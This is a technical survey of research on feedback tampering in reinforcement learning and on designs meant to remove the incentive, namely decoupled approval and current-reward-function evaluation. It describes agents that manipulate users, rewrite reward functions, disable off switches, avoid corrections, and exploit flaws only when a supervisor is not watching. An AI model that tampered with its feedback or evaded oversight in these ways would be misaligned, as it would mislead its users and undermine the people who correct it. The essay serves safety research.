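# Decoupled approval and current-reward-function evaluation as safeguards against feedback tampering

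## Feedback that an agent can corrupt

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring its actions and shifting it towards those that score higher. The scores may come from a person, a purpose-built program, or a model trained on people's judgements. Each of these sources is part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent can raise its scores by doing the task better or by interfering with the scoring, which is called feedback tampering. Two designs aim to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. Decoupled approval trains the agent on judgements of actions it did not carry out. Current-reward-function evaluation has the agent score the futures it predicts using the reward function in place when it chooses.

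*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) uses an automated personal assistant as its running example. To make the assistant useful, its developers ask its user from time to time how satisfied she is with her situation, and they train the assistant on her answers. Suppose the assistant introduces her to some addictive games. A few weeks later she mostly wants to play the next round, which makes her easy to predict and please, so her ratings go up. Her ratings are honest, but the assistant has changed her in a way she might well have refused at the start.

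Asking a user for ratings sooner gives the assistant less time to influence her, but early ratings can reward false claims that she has not yet had a chance to check. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a small language model as a shopping adviser on ratings that a larger model, playing the customer, gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, until customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The adviser had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the evaluator saw how the purchase turned out before rating it, satisfaction and real value rose together. But those outcomes came from a simulation that the adviser's words could not alter. A real user who waits to see how things turn out keeps using the assistant in the meantime, and it may influence her before she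 gives a rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built an artificial case of this kind, in which simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the answer, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they had gone ahead. The trained model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

So early ratings miss the consequences, and late ratings pass through a user whom the assistant has had time to alter.

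### Rewards, horizons and approval

A state is the situation at a given moment, including everything that affects what happens next. For the assistant, this includes the user's frame of mind. An action is what the agent does in a state, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how well things are going at that step. A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines states, actions and rewards in a world where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

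Agents usually optimise a sum of rewards over time, in which a reward *n* steps ahead has weight γ to the power *n*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0, the agent optimises myopically, counting only the immediate reward.

Most real tasks require foresight, but an agent trained on approval can optimise myopically because the evaluator supplies the foresight. An approval score for an action already takes the action's expected long-run consequences into account. Booking a dentist's appointment brings the user no pleasure today, but she can score it highly now because she expects to be glad of it later. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the scores rank the actions in each state by the evaluator's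 preference. The paper defines a policy as approval-optimal if it earns the highest expected approval in every state.

An agent that optimises approval myopically gains nothing by making its user easier to please next month, because it gives next month's scores no weight. It can still gain from an action that corrupts its own score. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that magnifies the user's screen, which may be a harmless convenience but also makes parts of the feedback form harder to notice.

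### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A standard agent optimises the observed reward. This causes problems when the two rewards differ, which can happen even without tampering.

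The standard example of gaming is a boat-racing game, described in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The game awards points for hitting targets, and the trained agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The agent exploited the designers' mistake in specifying the reward, without altering the scoring itself. User ratings can fail in this way too, even if users' preferences don't change. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from a team running a chatbot in production, describes how users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. Training on a model of the thumbs-up signal would therefore encourage flattery, and the team chose not to train on it directly.

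Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming, which violates the assumption of accurate feedback (the designer's scores reflect what the designer wants), from tampering, which violates the assumption of secure feedback (the scores arrive as the evaluator meant them). They imagine an AI that manages an economy and earns reward from a basket of indicators. If the basket leaves out something important, the AI can game it. If the AI influences survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment doesn't change, it is tampering. Decoupled approval and current-reward-function evaluation address only tampering, so neither fixes a badly chosen objective.

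The line between tampering and legitimate influence is less clear than these examples suggest. Agents often influence their evaluators in ways nobody minds, and the user's own corrections also change the reward function. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues have the designer state the conditions under which the reward function should end up matching the intended one, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. Reward function tampering then means influencing the function by making one of those conditions fail. An MDP alone is therefore not enough to identify tampering, because someone also has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate.

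Corruption can enter at three places. An agent may change the code of the reward function or the number that the code outputs. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical system administrator program that finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly, raises it far beyond the normal range, and encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower the value again. The paper distinguishes this from rewriting the reward function, because a changed signal affects one step, while a changed function can keep giving wrong rewards indefinitely.

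Many reward functions are learned from human feedback, which the agent may corrupt. The assistant with the addictive games does this. So would a robot that receives updates from its manufacturer by radio and works out how to send itself an update that gives every outcome the maximum reward. Tampering with the code or the training feedback changes the implemented reward function, so both count as reward function tampering.

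In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function intact but gives it false information. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime might black out its cameras. Here again, tampering is hard to distinguish from gaming. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt may point its camera at the clean part of the room, without damaging any sensor. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when the agent pushes the relation between the facts and the inputs outside the range that the designers intended, and they treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming.

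### The corrupt feedback MDP

To prove anything about tampering one needs a model in which it can happen, and the ordinary MDP is no use for this because the reward that the agent sees is the true reward by definition. Everitt and colleagues proposed a first extension in 2017, in which a corruption function acts on the reward in each state. Kumar and colleagues generalised it from rewards to feedback of any kind, and the result is the corrupt feedback MDP:

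$$\mu = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{K}, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$$

Most of the symbols come from the ordinary MDP. $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $p$ gives the probability of each starting state, $f$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $r$ is the true reward function for the intended task, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new parts are the set $\mathcal{K}$ of queries the agent may put to the evaluator, the set $\mathcal{D}$ of possible replies, and the corruption function $c$.

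One step runs as follows. In state $S_t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$. The evaluator's true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where the feedback function $\delta$ says what an untampered evaluator would reply to that query in that state. The world moves on to $S_{t+1}$, and the agent receives

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

The agent learns from $\tilde{D}$ and never sees $D$. It also never sees $r$, which serves only to measure how well it did in the end. The tuple deliberately omits the feedback function. The environment fixes the task and the ways in which corruption can occur, while the agent's designer chooses what feedback to ask the evaluator for, such as rewards, demonstrations or approval.

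For the assistant, $S_t$ includes the user's state of mind, and $r$ is her satisfaction according to the preferences she would have had without manipulation. The corruption function represents the difference between those preferences and what she reports. Suppose she would score an evening of the addictive game at 2 out of 5 without manipulation, but being hooked makes her add two points to everything connected with the assistant. Then $D$ is 2 and $\tilde{D}$ is 4, so training reinforces the game.

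In the formula, corruption depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state that the action $A_t$ helped bring about, so an action can corrupt the feedback that arrives right after it. In standard reinforcement learning, the query $K_t$ is always the action taken, $K_t = A_t$, so an action can corrupt its own evaluation. Corruption may also depend on $K_t$, so the formula can represent a user whom the assistant has biased in favour of games and nothing else.

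The model makes two simplifications. It represents corruption of the evaluator's reply but assumes that the evaluator saw the situation correctly, so modeling a covered camera requires extending the formalism. It also uses one corruption function for every kind of feedback, although some kinds can be corrupted while others stay accurate. For example, a person who reads false news may approve of a bad action while her bank balance, which also measures the action, stays accurate. Kumar and colleagues handled these complications in a physical simulation, REALab, rather than in the mathematics.

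### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

Could a clever enough learner see through any corruption? Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that it could not. Their theorem measures a policy by its regret, the amount of true reward by which it falls short of an optimal policy that knows which world it is in. True rewards lie between 0 and 1 at evenly spaced levels. The class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and length of time $t$,

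$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}, s_0, t).$$

In words, the worst-case regret of any policy, however it learns, is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each world, with true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ and corruption function $C_s$, with a mirror world whose true reward is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and whose corruption function maps $x$ to $C_s(1 - x)$. The new corruption function undoes the flip before applying $C_s$, so the observed reward is the same in both worlds. The agent therefore has the same experiences with the same probabilities, and it behaves the same way. If it collects true reward $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world.

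$M$ and $m$ are the most and the least true reward that any policy could collect in the original world. The agent's regret in that world is $M - G$. In the mirror, the best attainable total is $t - m$, so the regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is at least $(M - m)/2$. Choosing the original world to make $M - m$ as large as possible gives the theorem.

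The paper gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor reads maximum when it stands in the shower. The water may have short-circuited the sensor, but if any corruption is possible, it is equally possible that the shower reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. The robot could limit the damage by spending half its time on each activity. In the simplest version, where one activity is worth 1 and the other 0, this policy loses half of the available reward whichever reading is corrupt, which is exactly the bound.

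The argument carries over to the corrupt feedback MDP. If the sign of every true reward and every true score were reversed, and the corruption function restored the scores' original signs before doing whatever else it does, no choice of queries would reveal that the evaluator's preferences were now the opposite of what they had been. Uesato and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the corruption function overwrites all feedback with a constant, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

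Every positive result therefore rests on some restriction on $c$, and it is fair to ask of each restriction how it shuts out the mirror world. Everitt and colleagues assume in 2017 that certain states are safe, for instance when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most some number *q* of the others are corrupt. In a safe state a flipped reward would show. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that corruption is "spiky", roughly that false rewards jut out from those of neighbouring states, and give an algorithm that finds the corrupt states and lets an ordinary learner reach the optimal policy. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption is additive and query-independent:

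$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s$$

Each state $s$ has a fixed offset $c_s$ that is the same whatever the agent asks about, as with a button that adds ten points to all feedback. An offset can inflate scores without limit but cannot reverse their order, which rules out the mirror world.

An assumption of this sort makes learning possible but does not guarantee it. The 2017 paper shows that agents using Bayesian reasoning about possible corruption can still come close to the maximum regret, even with safe states, a limit on the number of corrupt states, and an environment chosen to be easy. An assumption can also sound natural without being realistic. The lagoon and the shower both violate the assumption that observed reward stays close to true reward, since each pairs a high observed reward with a true reward at or near zero.

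### Reading an incentive off a diagram

The corrupt feedback MDP describes what can go wrong with the data. Causal influence diagrams are the usual tool for determining whether an agent of a given design stands to gain from making it go wrong, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats them formally. A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it optimises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one node may causally affect the other, while an arrow into a square means only that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides.

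Take the assistant. Its suggestion affects which of the user's tasks get done, and this affects her rating. Its suggestion also affects her preferences, and these affect her rating too:

suggestion → tasks done → rating

suggestion → user's preferences → rating

The designers want the agent to work along the upper path. The lower path marks a possible incentive to tamper. *Agent Incentives* formalizes this as an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X*. The agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, expected utility would differ if the decision could act on *X* alone, with its other effects held fixed. For diagrams with a single decision, the paper proves that such an incentive is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility.

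If no chain of arrows leads from the decision through the user's preferences to the optimised quantity, the agent cannot gain by influencing her preferences, whatever the numbers are and however capable it is. If there is such a path, some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. For example, an agent has nothing to gain by rewriting a reward function that already gives the maximum to every state, even though the diagram contains the path.

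The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to push people towards opinions that make their clicking more predictable. The proposed change is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user as she originally was. Changing her opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the system still has an incentive to find posts she would like. This works only if the model accurately predicts the original user's clicks. A model trained on people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted would bring that influence back into the reward.

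An agent may still influence a variable after its incentive to do so is removed. The redesigned recommender, for example, may change opinions as a side effect of showing people what they like, though it gains nothing from the change. Everitt and colleagues also point out that if every path from an observation to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

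The method has limits that its inventors acknowledge. The arrows have to be drawn correctly, and leaving one out by mistake gives false reassurance. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time.

### Guarding the channel or removing the incentive

One response is to treat tampering as a security problem. Developers can put the reward computation out of the agent's reach, encrypt it, install tripwires, or train a detector and subtract reward whenever it detects tampering. They can also train the agent on data collected beforehand, so that its actions cannot affect the feedback, although in practice such training tends to alternate with new rounds of data collection. Guarding the reward computation often works. For example, simulators keep the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and robotics laboratories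 keep the computer that calculates rewards away from the robot.

The assistant is harder to guard against, because it cannot do its job without talking to the person who rates it. Detection is also difficult, because it has to recognise every form that tampering might take, and checking can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine a trading firm whose AI finds small changes to the accounting program that overstate the value of hard-to-price assets. Selling everything at regular intervals would expose the error, but no firm would want to bear the cost. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

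The alternative to guarding the feedback is to change the agent's objective so that tampering no longer increases it. Current-reward-function evaluation removes the arrow from later versions of the reward function to the reward that the agent is optimising now. Decoupled approval leaves the feedback open to corruption but separates the action being judged from the action that might corrupt it. With either method, greater capability gives the agent no new reason to tamper, a guarantee that locks cannot provide. This protection depends on the assumptions about $c$ or about the arrows, however, and it does not prevent accidents. An agent that tries random actions while it learns may damage its feedback without any incentive to do so, so guards remain useful.

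## Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function

Suppose a robot earns one point for each box it sorts, and it can edit the program that awards the points so that each box earns a thousand. A standard agent values each box sorted after the edit at a thousand points, because that is the reward it would receive. Under current-reward-function evaluation, the agent values each of those boxes at one point, because that is what the program awards when the agent makes its decision. The agent still has a reason to sort boxes, but the edit itself adds no value.

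Write $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ for the reward in state $S_t$ when the reward function has the settings $\Theta_t$. The settings include everything about the function that can change, such as the points per box or the weights of a learned model. If the agent decides at time $k$ and the task ends at time $m$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

while a current-reward agent maximises the expected value of

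$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The two formulas differ only in one subscript. The settings $\Theta_k$ are already in place when the agent acts at time $k$, so its action cannot affect them. At time $k+1$ the agent repeats the calculation with $\Theta_{k+1}$, even if the settings have changed.

A current-reward agent has to score states that have not occurred, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the reward for the state it is in. In its basic form, the design therefore needs a model that predicts future states and a way to query the reward function about them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows the function's settings.

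Deducting points for tampering does not work in general for a standard agent, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2021, because the deduction is part of the original reward function and disappears when the agent replaces that function. A current-reward agent would still count the deduction, since it scores the tampered future with the original function.

### From Gödel machines to realistic agents

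The idea goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, the formula for what the program should maximise. Before making a change, the program must prove that switching to the new code now would yield more expected utility than leaving the old code running. The proof uses the current utility function, so the program can adopt a new one only if doing so yields more expected utility under the old one. The old code would also keep searching for improvements, so a change that passes the test has higher expected utility than waiting for a later one.

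Requiring a proof creates its own difficulties. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, considered agents that accept a change to themselves only if they can prove it is good. Such an agent may approve obviously bad changes if its logic is so strong that it becomes inconsistent, and cannot approve even obviously good ones if its logic is too weak.

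A more important gap for tampering is that the Gödel machine's typical utility function adds up reward inputs, which are numbers that reach the machine from outside. The machine has no reason to replace this sum with one that is easier to maximize, but it gains from anything that makes the inputs larger, so protecting the formula achieves little if the machine can influence them. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, and in which the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

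In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that works out the value of a future itself, by applying its utility function to the observations it predicts. He called it an observation-utility maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts it with an agent that maximises presses of a reward button, which gains by taking control of the button. Building the button into the agent as a sealed box does not help, because the agent then gains by taking control of the box. Dewey's agent scores any plan to alter its utility function with the function it has now, which removes the incentive to alter it. Such an agent can still learn its utility function from people, but it may then gain by drugging them to make its job easier.

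Predicted observations can also mislead. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent access to a "delusion box" that let them control their own inputs. The box undermined three of them, including one that pursued a goal instead of reward. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected. Current-reward evaluation addresses reward function tampering, but input tampering needs a separate remedy.

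*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, gives an early proof about reward function tampering. An agent will never change its utility function if it compares policies using its present one and changes itself only for a strict gain. Because the proof requires a strict gain, it does not cover an agent that is indifferent between changing and staying the same and breaks the tie at random.

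*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed when such ties are dangerous. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation. Whether it has a reason to use the command depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and which policy it predicts it will follow.

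| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to follow | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at each future step | Either | Encourages it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The one that results from the change | Discourages harmful changes |

For the hedonistic agent, sending the command is the best possible action. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no future can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Sending the command secures this maximum, whatever chess moves follow. Agents built to maximise the reward they receive at each step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, have the same incentive. At worst, such an agent would then pursue only its own survival, to keep receiving the maximum reward.

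The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep following its current policy even after it has been changed. If two actions make the same chess move but one also sends the command, the agent predicts the same later moves and results for both. It therefore gives them the same value and has no reason to either send or avoid the command, so it may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent predicts what its altered self would do. After the command, the new function would rate every move equally, so the agent would play badly and lose, and the current function gives losing a low score. The general proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent has so far acted optimally by its first utility function and is now choosing its next policy. A successor that would act worse in any situation that might come next has a lower expected value than the present policy, so choosing it would not be optimal.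 Every successor the agent chooses is therefore as good as the original by the original function, however the agent breaks ties. A successor may still act badly in situations that never arise under the policy.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what changing itself would do. It also does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins, because this changes only the function's input. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. The ignorant agent is therefore a design to avoid, but its indifference to self-modification is useful when the utility function itself is wrong.

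### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2021 with a small gridworld, a simulated room divided into tiles. The agent can push two rocks and a diamond around the room, and at each step it receives a reward based on which objects are in a goal area. The designers want the diamond in the goal area, but the initial reward function has the values backwards, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond.

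The reward function can change in two ways. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the values to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also step on two settings tiles, one for rocks and one for diamonds, each of which flips the corresponding value between −1 and +1. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or visit the settings tiles. Doing either counts as tampering.

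A standard agent avoids the correction, flips the value of diamonds to +1, and pushes everything into the goal area. With three objects at one point each, it receives 3 per step, the most that any settings allow. A current-reward agent scores the same outcome with the reward function it has at the start. The two rocks add 2 and the diamond subtracts 1, for a total of 1. Leaving the diamond out would score 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

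In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in a similar gridworld, where the agent could push words around to change which objects earned reward. The standard agent soon learned to change the words and collect the more plentiful rocks. It received more reward than the current-reward agent but collected far fewer diamonds. The current-reward agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and at each moment it maximised the estimate for the object that the current wording rewarded. This did not require a model of the room. Because the initial reward function was correct, the experiment shows that the incentive to tamper disappears, but not whether the agent would accept a correction.

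### Predicting one's own later actions

An agent that scores future outcomes with its current reward function still needs a way to predict those outcomes. A change to the reward function affects them through the agent's own later actions. For example, an agent that has moved rocks into the goal area may visit the user, receive the corrected function, and start taking the rocks out again. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), because the new reward function changes which plan the agent prefers. A TI-considering agent accounts for how a changed function would alter its later actions, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would act on its present function for the rest of the task.

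In the gridworld, the direct route from the agent's starting point to the objects crosses the user's tile, and a detour around it is slightly longer. Suppose the objects will spend ten scored steps in the goal area. A TI-considering agent predicts that it would collect rocks after the detour, worth 20 in total under the current function, but would collect the diamond after meeting the user, worth −10 under the current function. So it takes the detour. A TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will collect rocks on either route, for 20 in total, so the detour would only waste time. It walks over the user's tile, receives the corrected function, and collects the diamond.

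| Agent | Objects in the goal area | Reward received per step | Score by the initial function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| TI-considering | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worse by the designers' measure than the agent that tampers, because it preserves its current reward function, which is wrong, while the tampering agent at least delivers the diamond. The TI-ignoring agent does best by that measure, although it receives the least reward and scores lowest by its initial reward function.

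The two agents also choose their actions by different calculations. The TI-considering agent starts with the last decision and works backwards. For every state and possible reward function, it finds the action it would choose, then uses these choices to evaluate the preceding decision. The TI-ignoring agent compares whole plans under the current reward function and does not need to predict how that function might change.

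Everitt and colleagues equate the TI-considering agent with the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. The TI-ignoring agent, like the ignorant agent, predicts that its present policy will stay in control. An agent that predicts this may damage itself, but the user can also correct it.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self shares them. This argument applies to agents that predict how a change of goals would affect their behaviour, but not to TI-ignoring agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from the 2016 and 2021 results that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has a formally derived incentive to modify that enforcement. This fairly describes standard agents and, for corrections to the reward function, TI-considering ones. It does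 not hold for all agents, because the 2021 paper derives the opposite result for TI-ignoring agents.

### What the guarantees assume

The 2021 paper states a guarantee for each kind of current-reward agent. Under Claim 2, if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence the function is to preserve it. The agent may still accept a new function if every policy that is optimal under the new one is also optimal under the old one. Under Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the reward function if the function is private and state-based.

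Both claims come from causal influence diagrams. For the TI-considering agent, one path runs from its action through the later reward function to its later action, then to a later state and the present score:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → score by the current function

The TI-ignoring agent predicts its later actions from its current reward function, so its diagram does not contain this path. The three assumptions rule out other paths, but any of these assumptions can fail.

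The reward function is **private** if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function and respond to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose an agent's current function does not reward honesty, and a trading partner will keep an agreement only if it sees that the function does. Each side earns 1 if both cheat and 3 if both are honest, and a side that cheats an honest partner earns 5. A TI-considering agent predicts that with an honest function it would keep the agreement and earn 3 instead of 1, so it gains by making the change. A TI-ignoring agent also gains by making the change, but it predicts that it will win the partner's trust and then cheat, earning 5. In fact, the new function would lead it to keep the agreement.

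Developers can break this assumption just by supervising the agent. If they inspect its reward function and shut the agent down when the function looks wrong, the function affects what happens next. Even a TI-ignoring agent may then gain by making the function look right.

The **uninformative** assumption is that once the agent knows the present state and its own action, the reward function gives it no further information about what will happen next. The assumption fails if the user's corrections reveal something useful. For example, an agent could flip a setting and see whether anyone resets it, to learn whether the user is watching. A TI-considering agent may gain from such a test, because it plans for later versions of itself that can use the answer. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later versions would not see the new reward function, so it has no use for the test, and Claim 3 does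 not need this assumption.

Under the state-based condition, the score for a future step depends on the state at that step, not on which reward function is in force then. Well-meant additions to a reward function can violate this condition. For example, designers might add a point for every step on which the function in use is one the user has approved. The current function then scores some later functions higher than others, so the agent has a reason to influence which one it gets. It might seek the user's approval honestly, or press the user to approve whichever function is easiest to install.

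Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings and recommend judging case by case how far each one fails. Privacy is probably the hardest to achieve, because people who deploy an agent have good reasons to look at its objective and act on what they find.

### What common learning algorithms do

Some standard algorithms already behave like one way of planning or the other, so neither has to be programmed explicitly. The evidence comes from work on interruptions, in which an operator temporarily takes control of the agent's actions. An interruption resembles a change of reward function in that both make the agent's later actions differ from what it would now choose.

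*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the operator never meant to discourage the trips. A robot with more options might learn to disable its off switch.

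They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, even after many interruptions. Two standard algorithms differ on this. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target:

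$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if an operator forced it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for states where they are common, but do not affect the values that Q-learning eventually reaches.

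A small example shows how Sarsa and Q-learning differ. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, an agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step (1.8 in total) or move to a state that gives 1 per step (2 in total). In that second state, however, an operator interrupts at least half the time, and interrupted steps give no reward, so moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay, which avoids the operator, while Q-learning moves as if there were no operator.

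Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safe if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the probability that an interruption takes effect must start below 1, though it may rise towards 1. They also assumed that the reward function is correct, and left open whether the results extend to methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward.

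*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies any process that replaces the agent's chosen action with another, including interruptions, safety constraints and physical damage. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep those that score best, maximise the reward that results after the replacement, so they learn to get around it. Q-learning ignores the replacement. Sarsa's behaviour depends on the version used. "Virtual" Sarsa, which updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, ignores the replacement, while "empirical" Sarsa, which uses the action that was carried out, accounts for replacements at later steps.

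One experiment tested whether agents would learn to deceive a supervisor. The agent chose to work either in a simulation or in reality, and in each it could complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned one point more in each. The supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation before letting the agent act in reality. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

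Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor caught them repeatedly. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw unsupervised. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to complete the task honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones to have, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward is flawed.

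Two further gridworlds show the drawback of this openness. In one, a supervisor can stop the agent with an off switch, which the agent can disable. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later movements erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore changes to their later actions, whether helpful or harmful, so they learned to leave the off switch alone but also to drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

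Everitt and colleagues infer from these two studies that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering. The inference is by analogy, because both studies change the agent's actions and leave its reward function fixed. Q-learning alone does not provide current-reward evaluation. If it learns from the rewards it receives, and those rewards rise after tampering, it will learn to tamper. Developers would have to train its estimates on scores from the current reward function to make it a current-reward agent.

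### Bribes, accidents and corrections

The whisky result suggests a simple attack on a TI-ignoring agent. An attacker offers the agent one point, under its current reward function, to install a new reward function the attacker has chosen. The agent predicts that it will carry on as before whether or not it accepts, so it accepts to gain the point. Some critics conclude that TI-ignoring agents are extremely unsafe.

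The attack would work without contradicting Claim 3. If the attacker pays once the function has changed, the function affects the world and is no longer private. If the attacker pays for an action, such as plugging in a memory stick, the agent acts to get the payment and the new function is a side effect. Claim 3 rules out a reason for the agent to influence the function, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to protect it. The same follows from the 2016 theorem on ignorant agents, because an agent that values changing and staying the same equally will choose whichever option comes with even a tiny bonus.

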